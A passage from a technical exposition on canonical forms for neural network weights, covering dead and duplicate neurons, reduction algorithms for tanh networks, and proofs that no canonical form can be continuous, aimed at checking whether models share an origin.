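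The first three conditions apply to other activation functions too, with one adjustment for ReLU: neurons with incoming weights and biases $(w, b)$ and $(2w, 2b)$ are also duplicates. But ReLU networks have further ambiguities. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2.$$

Neither side has a dead or duplicate neuron. No smaller network computes this function, because its graph has two corners and each corner requires its own neuron. But no rescaling or reordering of neurons turns one side into the other. So even after removing all dead and duplicate neurons from ReLU networks, a checker can't be sure that two networks computing the same function will have identical files.

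### The free weights in numbers

In a tanh layer with neurons (4, 1, 2), (2, 0, 5) and (3, −1, 0), each written as incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, the third neuron contributes nothing because its outgoing weight is 0. Changing it to (9, 7, 0) doesn't change the function. But when the checker sorts neurons by incoming weight, largest first, this change moves the dead neuron from second place to first and moves (4, 1, 2) from first to second. The arbitrary weights of a dead neuron can therefore affect the positions of live ones.

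For ReLU neurons, the result depends on the scale rule. The unit-norm rule keeps the direction of a dead neuron's incoming weights, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (−5, 12) becomes (−0.38, 0.92). The balanced rule multiplies the incoming weights by zero, because the outgoing norm is zero, and must then divide zero by zero to get the outgoing weights. If the checker defines that result as zero, all such neurons become identical, which is useful, but multiplying by zero is not a symmetry transformation.

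A neuron with zero incoming weights adds a constant to the network's output, so a change in the output bias can offset any change in that constant. If the neuron's bias is 0.5 and its outgoing weight is 2, it adds 2 tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.924 to the output for every input. With an output bias of 1, the total constant is 1.924. An outgoing weight of −1 and an output bias of 2.386 give the same total, as do infinitely many other combinations.

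When two neurons are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Martinelli and colleagues write the two weights as $\gamma a$ and $(1-\gamma)a$, where $\gamma$ can be any number. If $a = 5$, the weights could be 2 and 3, or 7 and −2, or 1,000 and −995. Sorting can put the larger weight first, but it doesn't determine the value of $\gamma$.

Choosing the smallest total norm doesn't determine how two duplicate ReLU neurons divide their outgoing weight either. If both neurons have an incoming norm of 1, then after balancing, each adds twice the size of its original outgoing weight to the sum of squares. Every split into two positive parts therefore gives the same total. For example, outgoing weights of 2 and 3 give 4 + 6 = 10, and two weights of 2.5 give 5 + 5 = 10. Balancing also makes the duplication harder to spot, because an uneven split gives the two neurons different incoming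 norms. The unit-norm rule makes their incoming weights identical again.

Neurons that are almost dead cause a different problem, because normalization can greatly magnify small changes in their weights. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (0.0003, 0.0004) and outgoing weight 2. The unit-norm rule divides the incoming weights by 0.0005, giving (0.6, 0.8). If a perturbation lowers the first weight by 0.001, the incoming weights become (−0.0007, 0.0004), which normalize to (−0.87, 0.50). The two weight vectors are 0.001 apart before normalization and 1.5 apart after it, a 1,500-fold increase. The network's function hardly changes, because the neuron's contribution is tiny in both cases.

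Balancing the same neuron magnifies the perturbation only about 55 times, because it enlarges the incoming weights less. Setting the outgoing norm to 1 would only double the perturbation, but that rule fails in the same way when the outgoing weights are tiny. In general, a rule that divides by a norm magnifies perturbations by about one over that norm.

Weight decay can produce neurons like this. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it shrinks every weight by 0.003% per training step. If a neuron receives no other updates, its weights will be 20 times smaller after 100,000 steps.

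### Dead by its weights, or silent on the data

A neuron that never activates on test data is not necessarily dead. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, point out that the neurons that never activated on their test data might be unable to activate at all, or might respond to patterns too rare to appear there. A checker can remove such a neuron without changing the function only if the neuron can never activate.

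A checker can sometimes determine from the weights alone that a neuron is dead. Once it has moved LayerNorm's learned scale and shift into the next layer, LayerNorm's output vector has length at most 64 when there are 4,096 activations. A ReLU neuron whose incoming weights have norm $n$ therefore can't activate on any input the model can receive if its bias is below $-64n$. Such a neuron may still satisfy none of Sussmann's conditions, because they cover all input vectors, including those LayerNorm can't produce.

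Now suppose the bias is $-10n$. If the activations pointed in random directions, the neuron would fire about once in $10^{23}$ inputs, so any dataset would be unlikely to show it firing. But an activation vector pointing along the neuron's incoming weights would make it fire strongly, so removing the neuron would change the function, however much text the checker had tested.

The condition is stricter for a gated neuron without biases. It is dead by its weights only if at least one of its gate, up or down weight vectors is zero. Otherwise, it contributes to the output for some input directions.

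### Reducing a tanh network to one standard file

The algorithm that Farrugia-Roberts gives for tanh networks with one hidden layer handles dead and duplicate neurons before it chooses signs and sorts:

1. If a neuron has zero outgoing weight, set its incoming weight and bias to zero as well.
2. If a neuron has zero incoming weight, add its constant contribution $a\tanh(b)$ to the output bias, and set all its weights to zero.
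3. If two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, add the outgoing weight of one to that of the other, and set the first neuron's weights to zero.
4. If two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases, do the same but subtract the outgoing weight.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until none of them applies to the remaining neurons.
6. Flip signs where necessary to make every remaining incoming weight positive. With several inputs, make the first nonzero incoming weight positive.
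7. Sort the neurons by decreasing incoming weight, and by decreasing bias where the incoming weights are equal.

For example, suppose the output bias is 1 and the neurons are (5, −3, 0), (0, 0.5, 2), (2, 1, 3), (−2, −1, 1) and (−1, 4, 6). The first neuron is dead. The second adds 0.924 to the output bias. The third and fourth have opposite input weights and biases, so they merge into (2, 1, 2). The fifth becomes (1, −4, −6) after a sign flip. The standard file has an output bias of 1.924 and the neurons (2, 1, 2), (1, −4, −6) and three blank neurons, each (0, 0, 0).

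Farrugia-Roberts proves that the network the algorithm returns computes the same function as the original, and that the algorithm returns the same network for all equivalent networks of the same size. Once the redundant neurons are blank, the others form an irreducible network, so by Sussmann's theorem only their order and signs can vary. Exact ties can't occur in the final sort, because the algorithm has already merged any neurons with the same incoming weight and bias.

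The canonical forms described so far choose one file from each orbit. The reduction goes further by choosing one file for each function, usually outside the orbit of the original file. It keeps the blank neurons so that the number of weights stays the same.

The repetition in step 5 is necessary because merging can create new dead neurons. For example, the neurons (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) merge into (2, 1, 0), which must also be removed. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) avoids the repetition by first removing neurons with zero incoming weights, then merging, then removing neurons with zero outgoing weights. For $h$ neurons, this takes on the order of $h \log h$ steps.

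An irreducible tanh network has a finite number of equivalent files, all separate points in weight space. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if the network is reducible, a path of straight segments joins any two equivalent files, with the function unchanged along the way. A single spare neuron is therefore enough to connect all orderings of the layer. Seven segments suffice if the function needs at most half of the available neurons.

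### Why merging needs a tolerance, and what that costs

The reduction tests for exact equality, so its output jumps when a perturbation separates two duplicates. The neurons (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −1) merge into (2, 1, 2) and a blank. If fine-tuning changes the first neuron to (2.001, 1, 3), the two neurons stay separate. The files before and after fine-tuning are 0.001 apart, but their standard files are 2.6 apart.

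An obvious remedy is to merge neurons whose incoming weights and biases differ by at most some tolerance. Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast greedy algorithm that takes the neurons in order and adds each to an existing group if it is close enough to the group's first member, or else starts a new group. The result depends on the order. With a tolerance of 1 and equal biases, incoming weights listed as 11, 10, 12 form one group, because 10 and 12 are both within 1 of 11, the first member. Listed as 10, 11, 12, they form two, because 12 is too far from 10. Sorting first would give reordered copies the same groups, but perturbing 11 to 11.001 would still move that neuron to a different group.

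Finding the best grouping is hard in a precise sense. Farrugia-Roberts asks whether, given a tanh network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and a number $r$, there is a network with the following two properties.

- None of its weights or biases differs from the corresponding one in the given network by more than $\varepsilon$.
- A network with at most $r$ hidden neurons can compute its function exactly.

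The problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Finding the smallest possible $r$ is at least as hard.

The proof treats each neuron's incoming weight and bias as a point in the plane. Neurons can merge if their points fit into a square with side length $2\varepsilon$, so finding a small network means covering all the points with few squares. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to arrange points so that a small enough cover exists only if a given logical formula has a solution. All outgoing weights in this construction are positive, which rules out cancellation. Another proof uses cancellation and is based on the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

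This is a worst-case result, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against reading too much into it because practical cases of NP-complete problems are often easy. For a checker, ambiguity may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. With a tolerance of 0.5, the incoming weights 10, 11 and 12 can be grouped as {10, 11} and {12} or as {10} and {11, 12}. Both groupings leave two neurons, so the definition of the smallest network doesn't determine which one to use.

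### Nearly equal functions with very different weights

Merging near-duplicates can also change the function a great deal, if their outgoing weights are large and have opposite signs. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold*, give the example

$$\frac{1}{h}\tanh\bigl((1+h)t\bigr) - \frac{1}{h}\tanh(t) \;\longrightarrow\; t\,\tanh'(t) \quad\text{as } h \to 0.$$

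The left side is a network with two neurons. As $h$ shrinks, their incoming weights approach each other and their outgoing weights grow without limit, but the output settles down, because the left side is the usual approximation to a derivative:

| $h$ | Outgoing weights | Output at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 and −10 | 0.3890 |
| 0.01 | 100 and −100 | 0.4168 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 and −1,000 | 0.4197 |
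| 0.0001 | 10,000 and −10,000 | 0.4199 |

Between $t = -1$ and $t = 1$, the outputs of the last two networks differ by less than 0.0005. Their weights are more than 12,000 apart, and no reordering or sign flip brings them closer. This is a failure of inverse stability, the property that networks computing close functions have close weights after the best possible alignment.

A single neuron can do something similar together with the output bias. Bioli and colleagues show that $e^{2b}(\tanh(t+b) - 1)$ approaches $-2e^{-2t}$ as the bias $b$ grows. The neuron's output is almost constant, so it looks nearly dead, but its outgoing weight is $e^{2b}$, which is about 22,000 at $b = 5$.

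Training can lead to such pairs. Martinelli and colleagues trained small networks from ordinary random starting points and found that a substantial share of runs entered what they call channels to infinity. Along a channel, two neurons' incoming weights converge while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions, and the training loss falls more and more slowly. The channels appeared in networks with one and with three hidden layers, and more often when the target function was rough. The solutions were about as good as the others. In the limit, the pair computes

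$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x) + (v \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w \cdot x),$$

where the second term is a gated linear unit, which a single ordinary neuron can't compute.

Training doesn't reach infinity in practice. In the toy example that Martinelli and colleagues analyse, gradient descent gets stuck when the loss becomes too steep in other directions. The distance between the incoming weights at that point is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so reducing the learning rate by a factor of 100 would let the outgoing weights grow about ten times larger. If a model has stopped in such a channel, fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate might change those weights substantially with little effect on the function.

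Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but haven't yet measured how common they are. Low-precision storage probably limits the extreme cases. In bfloat16, an incoming weight of 1.001 rounds to 1, so the pair with $h = 0.001$ becomes two exact duplicates that cancel, and its output at $t = 1$ drops from 0.42 to zero.

### When close functions do force close weights

Bioli and colleagues also prove that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer, the weights stay bounded when a sequence of networks with $n$ hidden neurons approaches the function of an irreducible network that also has $n$ hidden neurons. This holds even if the sequence approaches that function only on average over some bounded region of inputs, and even if the networks in the sequence are reducible.

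Together with Sussmann's theorem, this means that the weights approach those of the irreducible network, up to the order of the neurons and sign flips. If the weights stay bounded, some subsequence converges, and its limit computes the right function with $n$ neurons. The limit must be irreducible, since otherwise fewer than $n$ neurons could compute the same function, so it can differ from the given network only by a symmetry transformation.

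The theorem doesn't apply to the diverging pair because no tanh network with two neurons computes the limit $t\tanh'(t)$. It also doesn't apply if the limit needs fewer neurons than the networks in the sequence have. For example, replacing $1/h$ by $1/\sqrt{h}$ in the formula makes the pair's output approach zero while its outgoing weights still grow without bound. At $h = 0.0001$ the weights are 100 and −100, and the output at $t = 1$ is 0.0042. Any network with two spare neurons could contain a pair like this with little effect on its output.

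The theorem also doesn't give a numerical bound, so a checker can't use it to convert a difference in outputs into a difference in weights. Any such bound would be very loose near a reducible network. For example, two neurons with no bias and incoming weights 1 and 1.01 aren't duplicates, so they can belong to an irreducible network. But raising one outgoing weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes the output by at most about 0.0045.

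The result also holds for sigmoid networks. Bioli and colleagues cite earlier work on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. That work shows that inverse stability fails in general but holds for a restricted set of weights if the functions are compared by their slopes as well as their values.

### How common are dead neurons in language models?

Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code through the OPT language models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. Nearly all such neurons were in the first half of each network, and larger models had more of them.

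Most current models use gated neurons with smoother activation functions, and early measurements suggested that these models had almost no dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted a neuron as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their test data or, for ReLU, at exactly zero. In the first layer, 23.4% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 21.5% in Phi-2, which uses GELU without gates. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, 0.05% were dead, or about five neurons, and the share was even lower in Mistral and Qwen models.

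They attributed the low rates to the SiLU activation function. However, in *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found many dead neurons in two gated models trained with Muon, a recent optimizer. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, which can leave some neurons with persistently tiny updates. A neuron that contributes little receives a small gradient, so its next update is also small, and it may never recover.

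Dewulf and colleagues called a neuron dead if its share of the updates to both the gate and up projections was under 1% of the average and its typical activation was under 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first layer were dead. They found high utilization in the later layers of Laguna-XS.2, which divide their neurons among many small expert networks, where Muon's updates are naturally even.

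| Model | Neuron type | Part of the model | Dead neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | ReLU | some early layers | over 70% | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | first layer | 23.4% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | GELU | first layer | 21.5% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama 2 7B | gated | first layer | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Rnj-1 | gated | all layers | 1.1% | Dewulf and colleagues |
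| Laguna-XS.2 | gated | first layer | 28.6% | Dewulf and colleagues |

Training methods that encourage inactivity can raise the rate further. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty on activations to reduce the computation needed to run models. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of the neurons stayed inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens, with no evident loss of performance.

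All of these studies measure behaviour on data, so none shows that a neuron's weights make it dead. Dewulf and colleagues provide the best evidence that the inactivity isn't just an accident of the test data. They tested each model on web text, mathematics and code, and the sets of dead neurons overlapped by over 99% in both models. But their criteria allow a dead neuron to make small contributions, and they call the analysis preliminary because, without the training history, it is hard to tell a dead neuron from one that has learned a stable feature.

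There is less evidence on duplicates. Singh and Sajjad counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.8 on a set of yes-or-no questions. They found 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama 2 7B. A correlation of 0.8 is far from duplication, so most of these neurons probably couldn't be merged without changing the function the network computes. Quantization to 4 bits lowered the count in Phi-2 to 781,583 and raised it in Llama 2 7B to 23,315, so rounding doesn't consistently make neurons more alike. Quantization hardly affected the share of dead neurons in any model they tested.

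Dead neurons may be worth keeping when checking whether one model descends from another. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero throughout fine-tuning, it receives no gradient, so its weights don't change except for a uniform shrinkage from weight decay. The fine-tuned model therefore inherits them almost exactly. Because the function doesn't depend on these weights, learning the same task can't explain why two models share them. Reducing both models to a canonical form would set these weights to zero and erase some of the best evidence of a shared origin.

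## Why no canonical form can be continuous

The rules for ordering neurons, choosing signs and fixing the axes of attention heads are all discontinuous at some weights, where even a tiny change can make the canonical form jump. This makes checking harder, but every rule for neurons or attention heads has such jumps, and changing the rule only moves them to other weights.

### The exception: one number per neuron

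Sorting a list of single numbers is continuous. Suppose the list 5, 4.99, 3 changes to 4.985, 4.99, 3. The first two numbers trade ranks, but the sorted list only changes from (5, 4.99, 3) to (4.99, 4.985, 3). The sorted list moves a distance of 0.011, which is less than the 0.015 the unsorted list moves.

Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, show that the distance between two sorted lists equals the smallest distance that any reordering of the original lists can achieve. The reason is visible with two numbers in each list. If $a_1 \le a_2$ and $b_1 \le b_2$, then pairing them crosswise instead of in order changes the squared distance by

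$$(a_1-b_2)^2 + (a_2-b_1)^2 - (a_1-b_1)^2 - (a_2-b_2)^2 = 2(a_2-a_1)(b_2-b_1) \ge 0,$$

so the sorted pairing is never worse. Signs are just as easy to handle for a single number, because the absolute value is continuous.

A canonical form cannot be continuous because each neuron has at least two numbers, an incoming and an outgoing weight, that the form must keep together.

### Two neurons that trade places

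Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with two inputs, no biases and outgoing weights of 1. Their incoming weight vectors are $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$ and $(-\cos\varphi, -\sin\varphi)$, which are opposite points on a circle. As $\varphi$ increases continuously from 0 to 180 degrees, the vectors move around the circle, always a distance of 2 apart, and change from (1, 0), (−1, 0) to (−1, 0), (1, 0). The final network is the initial one with its neurons swapped, and both compute $|x_1|$.

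Suppose a continuous canonical form lists (1, 0) first at the start. At every later moment, the neuron in first place must be one of the two. The two never meet, so a continuous rule can't switch between them. It must keep the same neuron in first place throughout, and that neuron ends at (−1, 0). But the first and last files lie in the same orbit, so their canonical forms must be equal, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the rule lists (−1, 0) first at the start, or if it rescales the neurons, since no positive factor turns a weight vector into its opposite.

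If a rule orders the neurons by their first weight, largest first, its output jumps at 90 degrees. Between 89.9 and 90.1 degrees, the original weights move by 0.005, while the sorted weights move by 2.83. Another rule might jump at 45 degrees instead, but the jump is the same size anywhere on this path as long as the rule leaves the norms at 1.

The argument doesn't apply to single numbers, because two numbers can't change places continuously without becoming equal at some point, and swapping equal numbers changes nothing. Adding neurons or layers to a network doesn't avoid the problem, because the weights of two neurons in one layer can still circle each other while all other weights stay fixed.

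The same idea rules out a continuous sign rule. Treat all the weights of a tanh neuron, including its bias, as one vector and turn this vector gradually through half a circle, so that every number ends up negated. The neuron and its negative are never equal along the way. A continuous rule that keeps the neuron's sign at the start therefore still keeps it at the end, and returns the negative of its first answer for an equivalent network. (If the network has only one output, we can require every outgoing weight to be positive. This rule jumps only where an outgoing weight is zero, which means that the neuron is dead. Neurons in a language model have thousands of outgoing weights, so it doesn't apply there.)

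### Half a turn inside an attention head

For a head without rotary positions, write the head product as $M = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. A head in Llama 2 7B uses only 128 of 4,096 possible directions, so there is a unit vector $p$ perpendicular to all the $u_i$ and a unit vector $q$ perpendicular to all the $v_i$. Turn the first pair of singular vectors into these unused directions:

$$u_1(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; u_1 + \sin\varphi\; p, \qquad v_1(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; v_1 + \sin\varphi\; q.$$

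After half a turn, $u_1$ has become $-u_1$ and $v_1$ has become $-v_1$. The two minus signs cancel in the product, so $M$ returns to its starting value. But the first columns of the standard factors, $\sqrt{\sigma_1}\,u_1$ and $\sqrt{\sigma_1}\,v_1$, change sign when followed continuously through the turn. Any sign rule must therefore be discontinuous somewhere along the path. The singular values stay constant throughout, so this happens even if they are far apart.

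A canonical form that doesn't use the singular value decomposition can't be continuous either. Let $U(\varphi)$ be the matrix with columns $u_1(\varphi), u_2, \dots, u_k$. Any canonical query matrix has the form $U(\varphi)B(\varphi)$ for some invertible $k \times k$ matrix $B(\varphi)$. If the rule is continuous, the determinant of $B(\varphi)$ changes continuously and is never zero, so its sign stays the same. But after half a turn, the first column of $U$ has changed sign, so the first row of $B$ must also change sign to give the same query matrix as at the start. This reverses the sign of the determinant, which contradicts continuity.

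The argument depends on unused directions, which practical heads have because they are much narrower than the activations they read. If a head were as wide as those activations and its matrices had full rank, we could set $W_Q$ to the identity matrix and $W_K$ to $M^\top$, which is a continuous rule.

### The general theorems

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove such results for point clouds, which are sets of $n$ points with $d$ coordinates each, in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. They credit Zhang and colleagues with the earlier observation for permutations and add the one for rotations.

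| Symmetry | No continuous canonical form if | Example in a weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the points | $n > 1$ and $d > 1$ | the neurons of a layer |
| Rotating all points together | $n \ge d \ge 2$ | one plane of a rotary head ($d = 2$) |
| Rotating and reflecting | $n > d \ge 1$ | the sign of a tanh neuron ($d = 1$) |

In the last row, a tanh neuron counts as $n$ points on a line, one for each weight, and the only reflection is the sign flip. The row also covers the rotation that RMSNorm allows in the activations between layers. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for the 32,000 vocabulary entries alone far outnumber the 4,096 dimensions they occupy.

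The conditions for rotations are sharp. For instance, a continuous canonical form exists for rotations and reflections together when there are at most $d$ points. If the points are the columns of a square matrix $X$, this form is $(X^\top X)^{1/2}$, which depends only on the points' lengths and the angles between them.

For a rotary plane, each row of the query and key matrices is a point, and the permitted transformations rotate all these points together. An earlier section fixed the angle by turning the first row to point in the positive direction. Dym and colleagues give nearly the same rule as an example of a natural choice that is discontinuous, because a zero row has no direction. A rule could undo a half-turn gradually along the path, so the half-turn argument doesn't work here. Their proof that no continuous rule exists instead compares the homology groups, which describe the holes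 in a space, of the set of point clouds and the set of orbits.

The argument extends from point clouds to weights by restriction. A canonical form for all weight settings is also a canonical form for any subset that the symmetry transformations map to itself, so if no continuous canonical form exists on the subset, none exists on the full set. A layer of $n$ hidden neurons is a point cloud in which each neuron's weights and bias are the coordinates of a point.

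Excluding reducible networks does not always make a continuous canonical form possible for permutations and sign flips. A stronger theorem by Dym and colleagues rules one out for any finite group of symmetries acting on a connected set of weight settings, provided every transformation except the identity changes every setting in the set. Bioli and colleagues show that irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer and at least two inputs and two outputs meet both conditions, so no canonical form is continuous on this set. The set is connected because each way of being reducible requires at least two equations to hold at once, so a path can go around the reducible networks, as one can walk around a pole in a room.

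### What survives: continuity almost everywhere

Bioli and colleagues define the distance between two orbits as the smallest distance between their members, and prove that this is a true metric for irreducible tanh networks. Discontinuity arises only when a rule has to pick one member from each orbit. Canonical forms are members of their orbits, so they can't be closer together than the orbits are. Two canonical forms that nearly coincide are therefore good evidence that the networks are close, but a large distance between them may be due to a jump in which member the rule picks.

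A rule can also confine its jumps to a set of zero volume, as sorting by bias does. But the jumps must still form walls, which have one dimension fewer than the whole space. If a path could always go around them, two neurons could trade places without a jump, and the contradiction would return. In an attention head, repeated singular values don't form walls, because they require two independent conditions to hold at once, so the walls must come from the sign rule. Making a perturbation ten times smaller makes it about ten times less likely to cross a wall, but about a hundred times less likely to pass within its own length of a point with repeated singular values.

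LexiCan puts three-dimensional point clouds, such as molecules, into a standard position. It places the point farthest from the centre on the vertical axis, then fixes the remaining rotation by comparing descriptions of the cloud in dictionary order. In *Lexican*, Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026) prove that this method is locally Lipschitz almost everywhere, which is a precise version of continuity almost everywhere. It means that around almost every cloud there is a radius $\delta$ within which the canonical form changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the cloud.

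The theorem gives no lower limit for $\delta$ and no upper limit for $L$, and both can vary from cloud to cloud. Sanchez and colleagues also warn that it doesn't settle what happens for molecules, which may belong to special families with zero volume. They therefore perturbed molecules from QM-sym, a collection of symmetric molecules, and counted how often the canonical form moved by more than 0.1. For comparison, they did the same with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes its axes from the directions in which the points are most spread out:

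| Size of perturbation | Jumps with LexiCan | Jumps with PCA |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0% | 17.1% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 51.5% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 52.2% | 54.3% |

At the smallest size, LexiCan never jumped in 64,000 trials, as the theorem would lead us to expect for typical clouds. At the largest size, it jumped in more than half of the trials and was hardly better than PCA. In another test, a hydrogen peroxide molecule was slowly twisted through a symmetric shape, and LexiCan jumped 24 times over 12 rotated copies, compared with 3 times for PCA.

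A wide layer resembles the last row of the table. When a checker sorts neurons by norm, the smallest gap between norms sets the guaranteed radius. In the earlier example of 11,008 neurons with normally distributed weights, rounding to bfloat16 moves a typical norm by about 140,000 times the average smallest gap. The layer almost certainly has no exact ties, so the canonical form is continuous there, but only within a neighbourhood far smaller than any perturbation of interest. Sorting by a different single-number key can't avoid the crowding, because even 11,008 keys spaced evenly between 0 and 1 would be only 0.00009 apart.

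Dayan and colleagues avoid the issue in their proofs by considering only bounded sets of networks that stay some minimum distance away from ties. A checker can't rely on this restriction, because the networks it is given may be close to ties.

### Some discontinuous rules are better than others

Sverdlov and colleagues compare rules by their covering numbers. A rule's covering number is the number of balls of a fixed radius needed to cover all the canonical forms it can produce. A good rule maps similar point clouds to similar canonical forms, so its covering number is small. Lexicographic sorting does badly because, if all $n$ points have the same first coordinate, tiny changes to these coordinates can put the points in any of the $n!$ orders. For a fixed number of dimensions, the covering number of lexicographic sorting grows exponentially with $n$.

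An alternative is to order points by their position along a Hilbert curve, a winding curve that fills the space. Points that are close on the curve are also close in space, so swapping two neighbours in the list changes little. This order is still discontinuous, but its covering number grows only polynomially with $n$. On ModelNet40, a set of three-dimensional shapes in 40 classes, a simple network classified 44.1% of test shapes correctly with unsorted points, 69.2% with lexicographic sorting and 74.2% with the Hilbert order. A network that ignores order by design reached 75.5%.

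The advantage depends on having many points in few dimensions. A gated neuron in Llama 2 7B has 12,288 weights, more than the number of neurons in the layer. In so many dimensions, even the nearest neurons can be far apart, and swapping two neighbours on the curve is no longer a small change. The bound on the covering number also becomes useless because it is larger than the bound for unsorted neurons.

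Sverdlov and colleagues tested one canonical form on network weights and found that it made a plain classifier more accurate, but still much less accurate than a classifier built to ignore neuron order. The task was to recognize a handwritten digit from the weights of a small network that had learned to draw it. The plain classifier got 16.3% right without canonical forms and 31.1% with them, while the classifier built to ignore neuron order got 86.7%. On pictures of clothing, the figures were 14.4%, 40.0% and 65.5%.

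### Averaging over several orders

Since any rule that picks a single neuron order must be discontinuous somewhere, a checker could use several orders and average the results. Let $F$ be a continuous score that a program computes from an ordered weight file. A frame is a rule that selects several orders for each network, and the final score is the average of $F$ over them. Dym and colleagues prove that when each selected order counts equally, only the average over all $n!$ orders is guaranteed to be continuous for every $F$.

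Their solution is a weighted frame, in which an order loses its influence as it approaches a tie. For neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each written as a vector of $d$ numbers, it works as follows:

1. Choose fixed directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$ in advance.
2. For each direction $a_i$, sort the neurons by the number $a_i \cdot x_j$ and compute $F$ for the sorted file.
3. Give this result the weight $\min_{s \ne t} |a_i \cdot (x_s - x_t)|$, which is the smallest gap between the sort keys.
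4. Divide the weights by their sum and take the weighted average.

Suppose there are two neurons and two directions, with gaps of 0.0001 and 0.5, and that $F$ is 10 for one order of the neurons and 2 for the other. At first both directions give the order with score 10, so the average is 10. A perturbation then reverses the order of the keys in the first direction, again with a gap of 0.0001. Sorting by the first direction alone would make the score fall from 10 to 2. The weighted average falls only to 9.9984, because the reversed order has a weight of 0.0002. This weight is zero at the tie, so the average does not jump there.

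For every possible set of distinct neurons, the method needs at least one direction without ties. Dym and colleagues give the necessary number of directions as $n(d-1)$ in their theorem and as $(n-1)d$ in their summary table. The case of two neurons with three numbers each supports the table. These neurons tie in every direction perpendicular to their difference. Two directions can both be perpendicular to it, but three independent ones can't, so three are enough, while $n(d-1)$ would give four.

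For a large layer, the two formulas nearly agree. With 11,008 gated neurons of 12,288 weights each, $n(d-1)$ is 135,255,296 and $(n-1)d$ is 135,254,016. The checker would have to sort the layer and compute the score about 135 million times, roughly once per weight. That is far fewer than $n!$ times but still impractical for most scores.

Continuity also doesn't guarantee that the score changes slowly. In a wide layer, the smallest gap is tiny in nearly every direction, so rounding could completely change most of the weights in the average. Whether the average stays steady then depends on $F$. Dym and colleagues leave open the question of when a frame can provide a stronger guarantee, such as a bounded Lipschitz constant.

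The result is a score and not a weight file. Averaging the sorted files themselves would blend different neurons together, and the blend would generally lie outside the orbit. A weighted frame therefore gives the checker a continuous invariant, with nothing to hash as a standard copy of the model. (*Adaptive canonicalization* gives up the fixed standard copy in another way: *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) lets the choice of form depend on the network that will process it.)

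Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They turned each image into 100 points in the plane, listed in random order, and trained a small network to recognize the digit. They drew one order at random for each training step instead of computing the whole frame, and averaged over 1 to 25 random orders when testing. They also tried a second frame, which draws its sorting directions at random and stays continuous even where points coincide.

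| Method | 1 order | 5 orders | 10 orders | 25 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted frame for distinct points | 75.5% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Weighted frame for all point clouds | 74.2% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Random orders from all $n!$ | 21.0% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Leaving the points unsorted gave 25.5%, and sorting them by their horizontal coordinate, a discontinuous canonical form, gave 85.6%. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the arbitrary order, and continuity added about three percentage points. That gain required averaging over several orders. With a single order, the weighted frames did about ten percentage points worse than plain sorting. The test also used only 100 points with two coordinates each, where a complete frame needs at most 198 directions.

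## Comparing canonical forms after small weight changes

Every canonical form jumps somewhere, and in a wide layer even everyday changes to a model can trigger the jumps. Suppose someone reorders or rescales the neurons of a model, and the weights then change slightly through rounding or further training. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, write a matrix of such a copy as

$$W_B = L\,W_A\,R + E,$$

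where $W_A$ is the original matrix, $L$ and $R$ carry out the symmetry transformation, and $E$ collects everything else, from fine-tuning to pruning. A canonical form removes $L$ and $R$. If $E$ isn't zero, the comparison can still fail, either because the numbers differ slightly or because the order or basis jumps.

Take three GELU neurons, which allow only reordering, with incoming weights (2.00, 0, 0), (0, 2.01, 0) and (0, 0, 2.02). A copy lists them in a different order, and fine-tuning has raised the 2.00 to 2.03. The checker sorts both files by decreasing norm:

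| Place | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | (0, 0, 2.02) | (2.03, 0, 0) |
| 2nd | (0, 2.01, 0) | (0, 0, 2.02) |
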